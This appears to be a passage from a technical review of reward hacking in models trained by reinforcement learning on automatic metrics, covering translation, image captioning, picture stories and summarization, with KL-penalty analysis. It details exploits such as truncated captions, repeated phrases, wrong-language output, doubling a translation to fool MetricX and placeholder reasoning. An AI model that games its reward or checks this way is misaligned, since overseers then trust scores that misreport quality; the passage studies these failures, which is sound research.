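For English–German and English–Chinese, the best version was the initial model itself. The zeros in the BLEU row therefore compare a model with itself and don't show what further training on BLEU does to the text. If the model had begun to scramble its sentences and its BLEU on unseen text had fallen, the procedure would still have returned the initial model. But the result is evidence that MRT doesn't easily find a BLEU loophole that works on new sentences, because exploiting one would have raised the score.

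A fairer comparison would start from a model with as much to gain on BLEU as on BLEURT. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's new-domain model had room to improve on BLEU, but they did not check for loopholes.

The BLEURT run is more informative about the optimizer. With the same method, starting model and number of candidates, training on BLEURT reduced a competent translation model's BLEU score to zero within a few thousand updates. MRT is clearly strong enough to destroy a translation model when doing so raises the metric score. Weak optimization therefore can't be the whole reason training on BLEU leaves normal sentences intact, although MRT and REINFORCE differ enough that this result doesn't settle the matter for REINFORCE.

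BERTScore behaved much like BLEU. It peaked within 50 to 300 updates in every translation direction, and the other metrics stayed steady or rose slightly. BERTScore and BLEU both match individual words with the reference, so no fixed text can score well against all references.

### Did COMET and UniTE hold up?

Training on COMET or UniTE never produced a universal translation, and training on one usually raised the score on the other. But BLEU fell in every translation direction, by 4 to 11 points for English–German. Yan and colleagues think the models may have moved towards translations that had the right meaning but used different words from the reference.

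That reading is plausible for COMET but harder to accept for UniTE with the source, because training on it also lowered COMET and BLEURT scores in English–German. The agreement between COMET and UniTE is weak support in any case. Both build on the pretrained network XLM-RoBERTa, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same network tend to move together. Comparing the two would not reveal a flaw they share. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they had no human ratings to check the metrics against.

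### Adding word-level constraints

The group tried two repairs on the English–German BLEURT run. One mixed MRT with the ordinary training loss, which scores the model on each word of the human translation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, the collapse disappeared. BLEU and BERTScore stayed level while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE improved. Pure MRT had produced larger gains on those three metrics early in its run, before the collapse, but it also lowered BLEU.

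The other repair rewarded a combination of metrics. BLEURT with BERTScore worked, and so did BLEURT with COMET, which raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. Both combinations restored the entropy of the outputs to 11.55 bits. The second pairing's success suggests that word-level matching is not essential. A second metric helps if it doesn't overrate the same text. The hotel review, for example, gained 15% on BLEURT but lost 435% on COMET, so rewarding both metrics would not favor it.

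### Large language models trained on neural metrics

Since 2025, most work of this kind has used GRPO on large language models. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 13,130 Chinese–English examples, sampling eight outputs for each and using no KL penalty. One pass through the data in batches of eight is about 1,640 updates. The reward for quality was BLEU, the reference-free metric COMETKiwi, or the sum of the two. These are the English–Chinese scores of the larger model:

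| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Training on COMETKiwi lowered BLEU by 8 points and raised XCOMET, a held-out metric, by more than 9. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from literal translation to translation by meaning. But XCOMET belongs to the same family as COMETKiwi, so it is not an independent check. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) found that selecting translations with one neural metric distorts the relation between its scores and those of correlated metrics. The paper attributes the strong correlations among neural metrics to similar training data and architectures.

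The one clear exploit in the MT-R1-Zero runs involved a reward for format rather than translation quality. The model had to write out its reasoning before the translation, and this reward checked only that both parts were present and correctly marked. Models from the Llama and Tower families often filled the reasoning part with a placeholder.

Other runs did find loopholes in the quality metric. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, LLaMAX3, using MetricX without references. MetricX doesn't check which language the output is in, so the model mostly stopped using the right one. The group then added a language check to the reward, and after that a score for how well the words of the source and the output correspond:

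| Reward | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU out of / into seven test languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 / 18.8 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 / 3.3 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 / 13.7 |
| All three | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 / 20.9 |

SpBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU. The references averaged 62 tokens. With the language check alone, the model padded its translations and still scored below the initial model on spBLEU. Adding the word score fixed this. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, people preferred the final model's translations to the initial model's in 42% of comparisons and called 34% ties. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%.

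All these runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. It didn't prevent the switch of language, although a larger weight might have.

In the group's preliminary tests, a model with half a billion parameters exploited MetricX by writing its translation twice. MetricX can work with or without a reference and receives all its inputs as one string, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. The small model did this in 100% of cases, while the 8-billion-parameter models never did.

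The wrong-language exploit was known by 2024, when *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* penalized outputs in the wrong language or of unusual length while training on reference-free metrics. *MO-GRPO* shows how much the starting model matters. In its runs, a Llama model often stopped writing Chinese in a Chinese translation task. That model already wrote 14.7% of its outputs in the wrong language before training, so there were plenty of examples for training to reinforce. A Qwen model trained the same way improved without this exploit.

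The reward model can matter just as much. *GRRM* (2026) compared several rewards for GRPO, including BLEURT, and reports severe reward hacking with another, a language model that rates translations by generating text. With that reward, the score for translation out of English fell to 7.13. The paper attributes the failure to the reward model because it occurred whether or not the policy reasoned before translating.

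### How much training it takes

Longer training can make a useful run harmful, but a collapse doesn't always mean the policy has found a loophole. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained translation models of 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters on the average of COMETKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how close the source and the translation are in meaning. After about 3,000 updates, scores on a held-out metric related to ChrF had risen for all 13 target languages. For Traditional Chinese, the language with the largest gain, readers compared 50 pairs of translations by the smaller model and preferred the one from after training in 68% of pairs and the one from before in 8%.

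In a separate run of 10,000 updates on news text, the Tibetan score dropped below 2, from about 23 for the smaller initial model. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues blame the way GRPO scales rewards within a group of samples:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+0.0001}$$

Suppose half the samples score 0.6 and half 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.1, and the better samples get an advantage $A_i$ of almost 1. If the scores are 0.5001 and 0.4999 instead, the better samples still get an advantage of 0.5. So when all the samples score about the same, the policy makes large updates based on meaningless differences. This would damage the translations even if the metric had no loopholes. In their tests on Basque and Traditional Chinese, changing the strength of the KL penalty or removing it made little difference, perhaps because they trained only small adapters and froze the original weights.

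In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found the more familiar pattern, in which the reward keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. They worked on colloquial subtitles transcribed from videos, and trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of the model they wanted to improve, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. The reward rose throughout GRPO training, but the quality gap between the policy's translations and GPT-4o's, as judged by GPT-4o itself, first narrowed and then widened. The policy also began to add content that wasn't in the source. These problems could not be detected from the length of the translations.

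Li and colleagues conclude that the reward model had learned to recognize the initial model's mistakes but not the new ones. They therefore retrained it repeatedly on the policy's latest outputs. Training was still unstable, so they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU scores, which tied its ratings more closely to the wording of the stronger translations.

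## Image captioning: metrics whose loopholes training did find

Policy-gradient training has also exploited metrics about as simple as BLEU. The clearest cases come from image captioning, where a model describes a photograph in one sentence. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy on CIDEr, a metric that counts shared word sequences. The trained policy wrote captions such as "a tall building with a clock tower with a". On the validation images, 46.4% of its captions broke off like this, while none of the initial model's did.

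Most of these experiments use COCO, a collection of about 123,000 photographs. Each photograph has at least five captions written by different people, and all of them serve as references.

### Self-critical training

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues introduced the usual training method for captioning models in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016). For each image, the program samples a caption $y^s$ from the policy. It also produces the greedy caption $\hat y$, made by always taking the most probable next word, and uses that caption's score as the baseline:

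$$\Delta\theta \propto \big(r(y^s)-r(\hat y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y^s\mid x)$$

A sampled caption gains probability only if it scores higher than the greedy caption, the one the policy would normally give. Suppose the greedy caption scores 1.00 and two samples score 1.05 and 0.90. Without a baseline, REINFORCE raises the probability of both samples with similar weights, 1.05 and 0.90, so it takes many samples to tell them apart. With the greedy score as the baseline, the weights are 0.05 and −0.10, so a small advantage is much easier to distinguish from noise.

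The greedy baseline compares two captions of the same image, unlike the running average used in translation. It also rises as the policy's scores improve. Once the greedy caption contains a trick, a new sample has to score higher than that caption to earn a positive reward.

In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) called the method the new standard for training captioning models and improved it by changing the baseline.

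### How CIDEr rewards an unfinished caption

CIDEr gives each n-gram a weight that depends on its rarity. For an n-gram $k$ in a text $Z$, the weight is

$$g_k(Z)=\frac{h_k(Z)}{\sum_l h_l(Z)}\,\log\frac{|I|}{|I_k|}$$

where $h_k(Z)$ is the number of times $k$ occurs in $Z$, $|I|$ the number of images, and $|I_k|$ the number of images with $k$ in at least one reference. "With a" occurs in captions of all kinds and weighs little, while "a bottle" weighs a lot. The metric then takes the cosine similarity between the weights of the output $c$ and those of each of the $m$ references $s_j$:

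$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g(c)\cdot g(s_j)}{\lVert g(c)\rVert\,\lVert g(s_j)\rVert}$$

The final score averages this over n-grams of one to four words. A wrong rare word lowers the score sharply because it adds a lot to the length of the output's vector, which is in the denominator, and nothing to the match.

In a toy example, three reference captions begin "a man standing in a kitchen with a" and end in "bottle", "pan" and "knife". Only word pairs count. The pairs "in a" and "with a" have a weight of 1, pairs ending in the last noun have a weight of 6, and all other pairs have a weight of 3. The middle column shows the scores. The last column shows the scores when an end-of-sentence marker is added and also forms pairs. A final noun plus the marker has a weight of 6, "kitchen" plus the marker has a weight of 4, and "a" plus the marker has a weight of 8, because no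 human caption ends that way.

| Output | End not counted | End counted |
|---|---|---|
| a man standing in a kitchen | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| a man standing in a kitchen with a | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| a man standing in a kitchen with a bottle | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| a man standing in a kitchen with a dog | 0.57 | 0.39 |

If the metric ignores the end of the sentence, the broken caption scores higher than the complete one, even though one person did mention the bottle. Naming the noun raises the policy's score only if more than about 43% of the references name the same one. Otherwise the policy scores higher by stopping after "with a". If the metric counts the end marker, the complete caption scores higher.

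Researchers usually train on a variant, CIDEr-D, which also multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks as the difference in length between the output and the reference grows. In the toy case, this widens the score gap between the broken caption and the one that stops at "kitchen", because the broken caption's two extra words bring its length closer to the reference's nine.

### What happened when researchers left the end marker out

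Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, tested the marker's effect directly. They trained four initial models with self-critical training on CIDEr-D, once with the end marker counted and once without it. These are the averages on 5,000 test images, on the larger scale that researchers use for published scores:

| Training | CIDEr-D | Broken endings |
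|---|---|---|
| End marker counted | 128.9 | none |
| End marker not counted | 130.9 | 49.6% |
| Same captions with the fragments removed | 127.3 | none |

The whole advantage comes from the fragments. With the fragments removed, the captions score lower than those from training with the marker, so the policy had also learned a little less about describing images. About nine in ten of the broken captions ended in the word "a". Leaving the marker out of either the computation of the n-gram weights or the scoring of the captions brought the fragments back.

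Rennie and colleagues had already pointed out the marker's role but, according to Hu and colleagues, gave only a few examples and no figures. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports the same fault in video descriptions, such as "a woman is talking to a", which adding the marker to the references largely fixed. Hu and colleagues inspected the code behind 25 captioning systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that eight still left the marker out, twelve followed the standard method, and five could not be classified. When they trained one well-known system, AoANet, without the marker, its test score rose from 127.6 to 131.0, enough to rival the best systems of the following year.

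In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, broken caption endings accounted for nearly half of the CIDEr gain. Training raised their better model's CIDEr score from 95.1 to 105.7, and removing the broken endings lowered it to 100.8. Removing them also lowered BLEU from 32.3 to 30.8, which was still above the initial model's 29.2. So BLEU also rewards these endings when there are five references, although part of the drop may reflect shorter captions.

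A policy can use this loophole without seeing the references, because "with a" or "on a" will match something in almost any set of five captions. A broken ending is also close to normal writing, since it takes only one unlikely choice, stopping after "a". The initial model's finished captions contained no broken endings, but training samples words at random. If the initial model stops after "a" once in a thousand opportunities, and each caption contains three such opportunities, one pass through Guo and colleagues' 82,783 training images would produce about 250 broken captions, all of which adjust the same shared weights.

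Each added word also raises the score. In the toy case, adding "with" to the caption that stops at "kitchen" raises it from 0.67 to 0.74, and adding "a" raises it to 0.75. In Hu and colleagues' runs, the share of captions that broke off grew over the epochs and levelled off near one half. The toy case suggests why it went no further, since breaking off improves the score only where the policy is unsure which noun the references contain. Hu and colleagues found no simple rule for which captions broke off.

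Guo and colleagues' fix comes close to directly testing the sampling explanation. During training, they allowed the policy to choose a word only if it, together with the two or three words before it, occurred at least five times in human captions. This cut the choices at each step from more than 9,000 to an average of 56. The policy could no longer sample the broken endings, and it never learned them. They also drew ten captions per image and trained on the best one, which should have favored high-scoring fragments if any had been available.

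With four-word sequences, the restricted policy scored 102.0 on CIDEr, which was lower than the unrestricted policy's score but higher than that policy's score without its fragments. Ten volunteers compared the two policies' captions for 200 images. They preferred the restricted policy's captions in 400 of 1,000 judgments and the unrestricted policy's in 251, and called the rest equal. A later version used a neural language model to decide which words were allowed. It produced no broken endings and scored 105.9, matching the unrestricted policy on the usual test images, but it scored five points lower on COCO's own test server.

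### SPICE and endless captions

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained the same captioning model on several metrics. They didn't use the greedy baseline. To credit each word separately, their program completed the caption several times from that word onward and averaged the scores, then subtracted a baseline that a small network had learned to predict. The scores come from COCO's test server, here multiplied by 100:

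| Training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.4 | 94.7 | 25.1 |
| BLEU-4 | 34.6 | 96.6 | 24.9 |
| CIDEr | 33.3 | 99.5 | 24.9 |
| BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE combined | 33.2 | 101.3 | 25.7 |
| SPIDEr | 32.2 | 100.0 | 25.1 |

METEOR, which matches single words and favors recall, was used only in the combination, so this study doesn't show what it does alone. The 5.2-point gain from training on BLEU is far larger than the gains in translation on familiar text, but it depended on a capable optimizer. Liu's group got poor results on CIDEr and SPICE with Ranzato and colleagues' method, which mixes ordinary training with REINFORCE. Even on the combined metrics, that method at first reached a CIDEr-D score of only 92.4, below ordinary training. A better gradient algorithm and careful tuning raised the score to 99.1.

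SPICE was the metric with a serious loophole. It parses the reference captions and the output into graphs of objects, attributes and relations, then compares the two graphs. Earlier work had found that SPICE agreed with human ratings better than the older metrics did. But after training on SPICE alone, the policy described a photograph of a fire engine as "a red double decker bus on a city street" and then wrote "with a bus on the street" twice. The four published SPICE captions are each exactly 30 words long, the length at which the program cut captions off, so the policy had apparently stopped ending its sentences.

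This happens because repeating a relation adds nothing to the graph and so does not lower the score, while an additional phrase may match a relation in a reference caption. A policy can choose such phrases from the image alone, without seeing a reference. Phrases like "on a street" and "with a bus" are also common in ordinary captions, so the initial model would often have produced one too many, and each extra phrase could raise the score a little. Liu and colleagues published no captions from the middle of training, so it is an inference that the policy learned this gradually.

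They fixed this with SPIDEr, an equal mixture of SPICE and CIDEr. CIDEr gives padded captions a lower score because repeated phrases add weight that no reference matches. For the same fire engine, the SPIDEr-trained policy produced "a red fire truck is on a city street".

Liu and colleagues asked people with experience in rating captions to judge 492 images, with three raters for each. The raters found 38% of the captions from ordinary training "not bad", compared with 87% for a sample of human captions. Training on the four combined metrics did significantly better than ordinary training, and training on SPIDEr beat the combination by four percentage points despite lower scores on all four metrics. The raters never saw captions from models trained on SPICE, BLEU or CIDEr alone, so only Liu and colleagues judged the SPICE captions to be bad, though the examples strongly support their judgment.

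Mixed rewards are still in use. *MGRL-RSCC* (2026) trains a model to describe what has changed between two aerial or satellite images of the same place. Its reward combines BLEU and CIDEr with separate rewards for details and a penalty for being wrong about whether anything changed. The penalty is −1.0 if the caption misses a real change and −0.5 if it reports a change where there was none. Verbose captions have also returned with newer rewards. *CCCaption* (2026) lists three problems with reinforcement learning for captions: overly long descriptions, severe hallucinations, and reward hacking when a multimodal language model acts as the judge.

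### METEOR and ROUGE-L in picture stories

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, did train on METEOR alone, in a related task where a model writes a short story about five photographs. Each set of photographs had five human stories as references. They started from one trained model and changed only the metric:

| Reward | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
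| None (initial model) | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| METEOR | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| CIDEr | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

The METEOR policy wrote text like "They were to be a of the. They were to be in the." The ROUGE-L policy repeated "we the was a . and to the ." several times. Wang and colleagues report average scores of 40.2 and 33.8 for these two texts, exactly the same as the averages of the policies that wrote them. Perhaps each policy wrote much the same text for every set of photographs, as the BLEURT-trained translator did with its hotel review.

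Both metrics reward common words that a policy can supply without the references. METEOR's original formula combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

$$F=\frac{10PR}{R+9P}$$

METEOR gives 0.57 to an output with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.4, but 0.41 to one with the figures reversed, before a penalty for scattered matches that can at most halve the score. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. A story of several sentences will usually contain common words such as "the", "was", "a", "and" and "to" in an order that matches the reference. The METEOR result fits the earlier conjecture that recall made ChrF exploitable in the search without the reference.

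The nonsense captions produced at the end of training must have been very unlikely under the initial model, but they consisted of the most frequent words in the language. A policy could learn to produce them by replacing uncertain nouns, one at a time, with function words that are almost sure to match. Nobody has published the intermediate outputs that would confirm this.

Training on BLEU or CIDEr did not produce obvious nonsense, but it gave the policy little to learn from. Human stories about the same photographs differ so much that many sensible outputs scored close to zero on both metrics. When workers had to pick the human story from a pair, they chose the BLEU policy's story 23.4% of the time, about as often as the initial model's (22.4%). They chose the CIDEr policy's story only 13.8% of the time, although that policy's BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L scores had not fallen and its CIDEr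 score had dropped just from 8.7 to 8.1.

### Why captions and not translations

The best-supported difference is the metric itself. Wang and colleagues kept the model and the task fixed, and training produced nonsense with some rewards but not others. Hu and colleagues changed only the treatment of one token. The same optimizer found the loophole in one condition and had none to find in the other, so the optimizer's strength can't explain the contrast.

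Captioning models also have smaller vocabularies. Liu and colleagues used 8,855 words, while Choshen and colleagues' translation model used 30,715 tokens. Yehudai and colleagues showed that a smaller vocabulary helps reinforcement learning in translation, but nobody has varied the vocabulary in captioning to see whether loopholes become harder to find. Even with 9,000 words, there are 9,000^30 possible captions of 30 words, far too many to search fully. The policies found loopholes that began one or two choices away from ordinary captions, whereas a scrambled translation usually needs several unlikely choices in a row.

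The effects of caption length and the number of references are conjecture. Two extra words matter more in a nine-word caption than in a 25-word translation. A stock phrase can match any of a caption's five references, while a translation usually has only one. A caption could also stop almost anywhere, because a photograph leaves open how much to mention, while a source sentence largely determines what a translation must include. The greedy baseline may have made the small rewards for fragments easier to learn, but Liu and colleagues used a different baseline and their policy still found SPICE's loophole.

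BLEU most needs such a test. Guo and colleagues' figures suggest that it rewards broken endings in captions, but they trained their policy on CIDEr. Someone could train a captioning model on BLEU alone, leave the end marker out of the score, and count how many captions end with the word "a". If many did, BLEU's good record in translation would be due more to the task than to the metric.

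## Summarization and translation with training tied to the original model

Most of the captioning policies that learned to cut off or pad their sentences were trained only on a metric. Many translation and summarization systems add a second term to the objective that keeps the policy close to the initial model or to human text. If the systems with this second term were the only ones that kept writing normally, the term would explain much of BLEU's good record. A 2017 summarization experiment comes closest to testing this, because it trained the same model on the same metric with and without the second term.

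### Google's translation system

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described the neural translator that Google had built to improve on its phrase-based one. They trained it on human translations until it stopped improving, then continued with a mixed objective:

$$\mathcal{O}(\theta)=\alpha\,\log P_\theta(y^*\mid x)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(y)\,]$$

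The first term is the ordinary objective, the log probability of the human translation $y^*$, and the second is the expected reward. The weight $\alpha$ is typically 0.017.

Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a related score, GLEU, as the reward. GLEU pools all runs of one to four words, computes the output's precision and recall against the reference, and takes the smaller of the two. A short fragment has low recall and a padded text has low precision, so neither scores well. Anyone who can see the reference can still exploit the loophole in GLEU. In the earlier example about the minister, the good translation scores 0.48, while the reference with its two parts swapped scores 0.86.

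Ordinary training kept a real influence despite its weight of 0.017, because the rewards were small numbers too. The program drew 15 translations of each sentence and subtracted their average score from each one's score. If it also averaged the update over the 15, it raised the log probability of a translation that scored 0.1 above the average with a weight of 0.1/15, or about 0.007. The human translation had a weight of 0.017 every time.

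The group stopped when BLEU on a development set no longer improved. For English–French, this second stage took about 400,000 steps and three days.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English–French BLEU, average of 8 models | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–German BLEU, average of 8 models | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French BLEU, 8 models combined | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German BLEU, 8 models combined | 26.20 | 26.30 |
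| English–French human rating (0 to 6), 8 models combined | 4.46 | 4.44 |

People fluent in both languages rated English-to-French translations of 500 sentences, and the 0.81-point rise in BLEU had no visible effect on their ratings. Human translations of the same sentences averaged 4.82. Wu and colleagues at Google gave three possible reasons: the sample was small, the gain may be too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value. They then trained systems on Google's own, much larger data without reinforcement learning.

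The ratings are also evidence against a serious loophole, since broken sentences would have lowered them by far more than 0.02 points. Part of the BLEU gain seems to have come from more complete translations. With plain beam search, reinforcement learning raised the development score from 30.3 to 32.0. When the group adjusted beam search to correct for length and to favor translations that cover the whole source sentence, reinforcement learning raised the best score only from 31.4 to 32.2. The group attributes the smaller gain to the policy having already learned to cover the source, which left less for the adjustments to fix.

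The group added the ordinary loss to stabilize training and published no run without it. Their result therefore shows that a policy trained with this loss kept producing normal text, but not whether the loss was necessary.

### What ROUGE measures

The experiment with and without an anchor used ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count the single words and word pairs that an output shares with a reference summary. The version in this experiment combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ with equal weight:

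$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ROUGE-L, which also served as a reward for picture stories, uses the longest series of words that the two texts share in order. In its simplest form, if that series has $L$ words, the output has $m$ and the reference has $n$, then $P=L/m$ and $R=L/n$, so

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

In the earlier example, the good translation shares nine words in order with the reference, "the minister said that the talks would next week", so it scores 18/25, or 0.72. The shuffled version, which had the same BLEU score, shares only four words in order and scores 0.32.

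ROUGE-L has a different weakness, which is that it can reward extra words even when they don't belong to a finished sentence. If a policy adds one more word, with probability $q$ of lengthening the match, the expected score becomes $2(L+q)/(m+n+1)$. This is higher than before whenever $q$ is more than half the current score. For a summary that scores 0.36, adding any word with more than an 18% chance of matching raises the expected score. If the reference summary is likely to go on for another sentence, a lone "in" or "and" may well exceed that threshold.

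### Summaries trained on ROUGE alone

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent network on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The articles averaged 632 tokens and the human summaries 53. After ordinary training, they applied the self-critical method from image captioning, with ROUGE-L as the reward and a tenth of the earlier learning rate. Both runs started from the same trained model. One used only this reward, and the other combined it, at a weight of 0.9984, with the ordinary loss, at 0.0016.

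For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The policy trained on ROUGE-L alone had the best ROUGE-L score and by far the worst readability. The policy trained on a mix of ROUGE-L and the ordinary loss improved less on ROUGE-L, but readers rated its summaries slightly above those from ordinary training.

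One of the articles reports that the racing driver Jenson Button missed the Bahrain Grand Prix. The ROUGE-only policy began with two good sentences taken almost word for word from the article. Then it broke down, and the summary ended like this:

> The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. .

Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the ordinary model and 44.00 for the mixture. The other two models wrote mostly complete sentences, but a readable summary could still be inaccurate. The mixture's summary called Button "his team mate" in a sentence that doesn't say whose.

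Paulus and colleagues report that the most common fault of the ROUGE-only policy was short, truncated sentences towards the end of its summaries. The rule for adding a word predicts this, because after the policy has used the material most likely to match the reference summary, further fragments still have a fair chance of matching some of it. When the group also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

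The policy trained on ROUGE-L also improved on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which were held out in that run. A check using these related metrics would have passed a model that readers found much worse. A year later, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) omitted the ROUGE-only model's scores from its comparison because of the model's bad readability.

On a second dataset, from the New York Times, the mixture kept 94% of the ROUGE-L gain from the reward alone, compared with 39% on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. ROUGE-L rose from 40.41 to 43.27 with the reward alone and to 43.10 with the mixture. The loophole may have raised the score less there, since the summaries are shorter, but nobody rated the New York Times summaries, so this is a guess.

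This is strong evidence that an anchor can keep a policy away from a loophole it would otherwise find. But the ordinary loss also keeps training the model on human summaries, which a pure restraint would not do. The mixture run also ended with a lower ROUGE-L score, so part of its advantage may come from having changed less during training. Ratings of both policies at the same ROUGE-L score would separate these effects.

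The ROUGE-only run began from a trained model, sampled from its own policy and used a low learning rate, but it still produced the fragments. Those three restraints were therefore not enough to prevent the fragments in that run.

### What a KL penalty does

Later systems more often use a KL penalty. The objective is then the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the initial model $\pi_0$:

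$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big]$$

The best possible policy has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)+\beta\ln Z$. Putting that into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

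The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the optimum is $\pi^*$, which is the initial model's probability for each output multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose ordinary translations of a sentence hold nearly all the initial probability and score 0.3, while one strange text scores 1.0. If the strange text contains 13 tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, its initial probability is about $e^{-60}$, or one in $10^{26}$. Its advantage of 0.7 multiplies its weight relative to the ordinary translations by $e^{0.7/\beta}$. It dominates only if $0.7/\beta$ exceeds 60, which requires $\beta$ below about 0.012. At $\beta=0.05$ the factor is $e^{14}$, which raises the relative weight to only $e^{-46}$.

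A loophole that starts at $e^{-8}$, or about one output in 3,000, behaves very differently:

| Initial probability | Reward advantage | Dominates if $\beta$ is below | Relative weight at $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-60}$ | 0.7 | 0.012 | $e^{-46}$ |
| $e^{-8}$ | 0.7 | 0.088 | $e^{6}$, about 400 to 1 in favor |
| $e^{-8}$ | 0.1 | 0.013 | $e^{-6}$, about 400 to 1 against |

The number of such texts matters less than their probability. Callison-Burch and colleagues counted 40,320 arrangements of one sentence. If that many scrambles were equally likely and had the same score, their combined probability would be about $e^{-49}$, compared with $e^{-60}$ for a single scramble. The threshold for $\beta$ would rise only from 0.012 to 0.014.

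These figures describe the optimum, which a real run may never reach. A policy that draws a billion samples has practically no chance of drawing a text with a probability of $e^{-60}$, and rare tokens gain probability slowly even when the policy draws them. If a loophole is remote and no step toward it is rewarded, training would not have found it even without the penalty. The penalty matters more when the policy can sample the loophole from the start, or when a series of small gains leads to it, as probably happened with BLEURT's hotel review.

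In that second case, the penalty limits how far the policy can move in total from the initial model. A policy can't be optimal if its penalty exceeds its gain in reward. So with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the optimum is at most 20 nats from the initial model. For comparison, picking the best of 40 samples moves the distribution by at most about 2.7 nats.

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying BLEU by 100 without changing $\beta$ makes the penalty a hundred times weaker relative to the reward. A weak penalty also does little against a fault that the initial model already has. In the runs on MetricX by Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 7.7% of the initial model's outputs were in the wrong language. A policy that always makes this mistake is only $\ln(1/0.077)$, or 2.6 nats, from the initial model. With their weight of 0.01, the penalty for switching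 to that policy would be 0.026, if it worked as in the formula. Any larger gain on the metric would have outweighed it.

### How the ordinary loss differs from a KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages the policy from writing text that is unlikely under the initial model, while the ordinary loss penalizes it for giving human text a low probability. The policy's other outputs affect the ordinary loss only by taking probability away from the human text.

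Suppose a policy writes loophole text with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise writes as before. The log probability of the human text falls by $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. If the loophole has a reward advantage of $\Delta$ and the ordinary loss has a weight of $\alpha$, the objective changes by

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta-\alpha\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

which is highest at $\varepsilon=\alpha/\Delta$. With Google's weight of 0.017 and an advantage of 0.7, the optimal policy writes normally only 2.4% of the time. The initial probability of the loophole text doesn't enter the formula at all. A KL penalty with the same weight of 0.017 would hold the text that started at $e^{-60}$ to a relative weight of about $e^{-19}$.

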